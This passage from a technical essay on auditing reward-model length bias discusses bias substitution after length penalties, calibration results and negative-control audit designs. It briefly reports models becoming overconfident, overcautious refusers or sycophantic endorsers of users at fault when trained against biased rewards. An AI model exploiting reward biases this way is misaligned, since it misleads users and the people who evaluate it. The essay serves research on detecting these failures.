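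The paper interprets this as a move from one bias to another, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. The figures support only part of that interpretation. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 0.19, from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of this. Most of the increase therefore came from more wrong answers rather than higher confidence. A reward model's tendency to favour confident answers does not obviously explain why the language model got worse at trivia. The paper did not test whether the reward model favoured confident responses more strongly after training.

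Other side effects are possible. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment with a similar penalty in which the remaining problem was that the model refused too often out of caution. An auditor who tracked only confidence might have missed this.

### Whether confidence should have stayed the same

Stated confidence is a strict negative control outcome only if shortening responses cannot affect it. In this experiment, the model gave its best answer to each question and the probability that the answer was right. A probability takes only a few tokens, so the length penalty should have little direct effect on it. But the penalty may teach the model to leave out phrases such as "I think", and a model that has learned to sound sure may also give higher probabilities. The paper argues that penalising length removes hedges. If that is why confidence rose, the rise is a real effect of shortening,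 and stated confidence is not a strict negative control outcome here.

More basically, the GRPO experiment differs from the influenza studies in how treatment was assigned. Frail people avoided the vaccine, so deaths before the season revealed an error in the comparison. In the experiment, the researchers set the penalty independently of the models' characteristics, so a change in confidence is a side effect of the penalty and not a sign of confounding. Like monitoring for adverse reactions in a drug trial, this design can show that a correction does harm, but not whether the original estimate of length bias was wrong.

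MMLU is closer to a strict control, because the model answers with a single letter however long its other responses are. But an auditor who had tracked only MMLU and the share of correct answers the model abandoned under pressure would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was harmless.

The second of these measures covers only one kind of sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* separately analysed 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts in which they were at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage endorsement without making a model give way more often when a user objects.

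A further training run could help separate the explanations by keeping the length penalty but replacing the reward model's score with a constant, so that the language model gained reward only by being brief. If confidence rose just as much, shortening alone would be enough to explain the rise. If it rose only with the reward model's score, a bias in the reward model would be more likely.

### Why testing the reward model alone is not enough

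The GRPO experiment measured a language model after training. Most audits instead score a fixed set of texts, called the audit distribution. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such audit can distinguish removing a bias from shifting it elsewhere.

The proof uses three features of a response: its length l, its confidence c and its true quality q. The reward model adds them up, and the correction removes length:

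learned reward = l + c + q

corrected reward = c + q

Training makes high-reward responses more likely and penalizes moving away from the starting model with strength β. If the features of the starting model's responses are normally distributed, training on a sum of features changes the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features, divided by β. Removing l from the reward therefore changes average confidence by −cov(l, c)/β and average quality by −cov(l, q)/β. With β = 1, four starting models give four different outcomes.

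| cov(l, c) | cov(l, q) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful repair |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement, but another feature moves |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the audit texts are the same in all four cases, so any score calculated from them must also be the same, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every text. This applies to RewardBench accuracy, padding tests and neutral pairs.

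The paper counts any movement in another spurious feature as substitution, which is a broader definition than the name suggests. In the table, confidence falls, and a developer would probably welcome that. The proof works equally well with cov(l, c) = −0.5, which makes confidence rise, as it did in the experiment.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. *Reward Bias Substitution* also cites a study by Wen and colleagues, who trained language models against ten reward models of varying quality. The rank correlation between the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and the results was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Fixed texts are therefore informative about reward models in general, even though they can't be used to certify a particular correction.

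The proof also assumes that the audit texts do not come from the starting model. If they do, an auditor who knows β can predict the averages after training by weighting each response by e^(reward/β). But the prediction becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the starting model hardly ever produces.

A second theorem is that measuring true quality and the other spurious features after training is enough to tell the cases apart. This follows almost directly from their definitions. In practice, an auditor still needs a measure of true quality and a list of the features that might move.

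### Length corrections under best-of-N selection

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, propose a correction that needs no retraining. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias, they fit a smooth curve m through the scores of many responses, so that m(length) is roughly the average score at that length. They then subtract the difference between the two points on the curve:

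corrected lead = r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − [m(length of y) − m(length of y′)]

Suppose responses of 1,000 characters score 2.0 on average and responses of 400 characters score 1.2. If the average for its length is subtracted from each response's score, a 1,000-character response that scored 0.5 higher than a 400-character one ends up 0.3 lower.

The method raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models, with individual results ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. It assumes that long responses are, on average, no better or worse than short ones, but in RewardBench the shorter responses are more often correct. Removing a preference for length therefore probably helps more there than it would on a balanced benchmark.

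*Reward Bias Substitution* tested this calibration and the method of Fein and colleagues, which removes a "length direction" from the reward model's activations. Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, so the comparison is not entirely independent. A language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and the reward model chose one before each correction and one after it. The table gives results for AlpacaEval prompts, with correlations between length and score among responses to the same prompt. The length-adjusted win rates compare the responses chosen after a correction with those chosen before it, so 50 per cent means no change.

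| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After removing direction | Win rate, calibration (%) | Win rate, direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2 | 51.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1 | 51.5 |

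Best-of-N selection only compares responses to the same prompt, and among those the average size of the correlation rose slightly after calibration, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the models, the correlation also changed sign. Across all prompts together, the average size fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which made calibration look successful.

Differences between prompts could produce this result. Suppose prompts that call for longer answers also tend to get higher scores, by 0.5 for every 100 words, but length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. If most of the variation in length is between prompts, calibration will subtract nearly 0.5 for every 100 words, and the shorter of two equally good answers will win.

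On school mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five reward models preferring longer solutions. This fits the same explanation if harder problems need longer solutions and get lower scores. The accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent for AllenAI-Llama-8B, but changed by less than one percentage point for the other four models.

The effects are modest, with every win rate within two points of 50 per cent after calibration. The test tracked only length, so the two clear losses after calibration could be due to overcorrection or substitution. Calibration might work better if the curve used only differences among responses to the same prompt.

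*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including two in the paper's own tests. Twelve others reported better quality after training or selection but did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure quality at that stage. The paper concludes that none of the 30 provides enough evidence to certify a successful repair. The standard is strict, so this conclusion does not mean that most of the methods displaced a bias. The paper recommends tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two different starting models.

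### The nearest use of negative controls in auditing

No published study appears to apply a strict negative control outcome to a reward model. One obstacle is that an ordinary reward model has only one output. Another is that most researchers study length bias by editing texts, and controlling the treatment gives them less reason to look for confounding.

The closest explicit use of negative controls is in work on benchmarks. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) investigate whether language models score well on public test questions because those questions were in their training data. They compare accuracy on the public wording of each question with accuracy on newly written versions that have the same answer. A gap could mean that the model memorized the public wording, or only that the new versions are harder.

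Their control is a set of questions that have never been public, rewritten in the same way. No model can have seen these questions, so any gap must come from the rewriting. If the gap is between L and U for the public questions and between L₀ and U₀ for the control questions, the part due to earlier exposure is between

L − U₀ − ρ and U − L₀ + ρ

The term ρ is the largest difference the auditor will assume between the effects of rewriting in the two sets. Opoku and Banahene show the result for a range of ρ values chosen in advance. A length audit could do the same, with ρ as the largest plausible difference between the reward model's responses to padding and to ordinary extra text.

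An audit of five open models found no sign of an advantage from exposure, but a positive control suggests that the audit could miss one. Training four models on some of the public questions raised their accuracy by 25 points on the wording they had seen and by 19 points on new versions. The audit measures only the difference between these gains, about 6 points, so it misses an estimated 76 per cent of the effect (confidence interval 50 to 113 per cent).

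This control changes the questions and keeps accuracy as the outcome, so it alters the population, as a neutral pair does. It would not be a negative control outcome even if the system under test were a reward model.

### A proposed test with anchor pairs

A strict outcome control is easier to design for preference labels than for a reward model's scores. The protocol proposed below is meant to detect confounding by rater, in which people with different tastes see different texts. Nobody seems to have tried it.

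1. Choose an anchor pair, two responses to the same prompt that are equally correct but differ clearly in length. In a pilot, check that raters are divided about it.
2. Have every rater judge this pair before the main task, and keep the verdict from the system that writes the later responses.
3. Let the main task proceed as usual, with raters writing their own prompts if that is how the developer collects data.
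4. For each rater, calculate the average length of the responses they later received.
5. Test whether raters who chose the longer anchor response later received longer responses.

In this test, the length of the later responses is the treatment and the anchor verdict is the control outcome. The no-effect condition should hold because the rater gives the anchor verdict before seeing those responses. The shared-bias condition holds to the extent that the taste that decides the anchor verdict also influences the rater's later labels.

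The no-effect condition could still fail for people who already use the chatbot. If its long answers have led them to prefer long answers, and they keep asking the same kinds of question, their verdicts reflect earlier exposure to the same treatment. New users would be better raters for this purpose.

One anchor pair may not be enough. Suppose raters split evenly on the anchor pair, and the average length of the responses they later receive has a standard deviation of 80 words between raters. With 1,000 raters, the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 14 words between the two groups. But if people choose the response they usually favour only 80 per cent of the time, as the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* roughly imply, a true difference of 20 words will look like 12. Taking the majority verdict on five anchor pairs would raise this to nearly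 18. The pairs should cover several topics, because someone who likes long explanations of medicine may want short answers about code.

A failure would mean that people who like long answers supply a larger share of the labels for some prompts than for others. It would not mean that the reward model overrates length. The effect could be small. Suppose that people who chose the longer anchor response prefer the longer response in 70 per cent of later comparisons, and that everyone else does so in 50 per cent. If the first group supplies 60 per cent of the labels on some prompts instead of half, the longer response will win 62 per cent of those comparisons instead of 60. The developer could reweight the labels so that both groups count equally on every type of prompt, or assign some prompts to annotators at random.

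Passing the test would suggest that this taste did not determine which texts people saw. The test would not detect an error that all raters make, such as mistaking length for accuracy, because such an error does not vary with the verdict. It would also miss any preference for length that arises in training the reward model.

The developer can also test the protocol. If some raters receive randomly assigned prompts, the verdict should not predict length in that group. A clear association would suggest an error in the records or selective dropout among raters. As a positive control, the developer could send prompts that need long answers to some of the raters who chose the longer anchor response. If the test did not detect this, a pass on the real data would mean very little.
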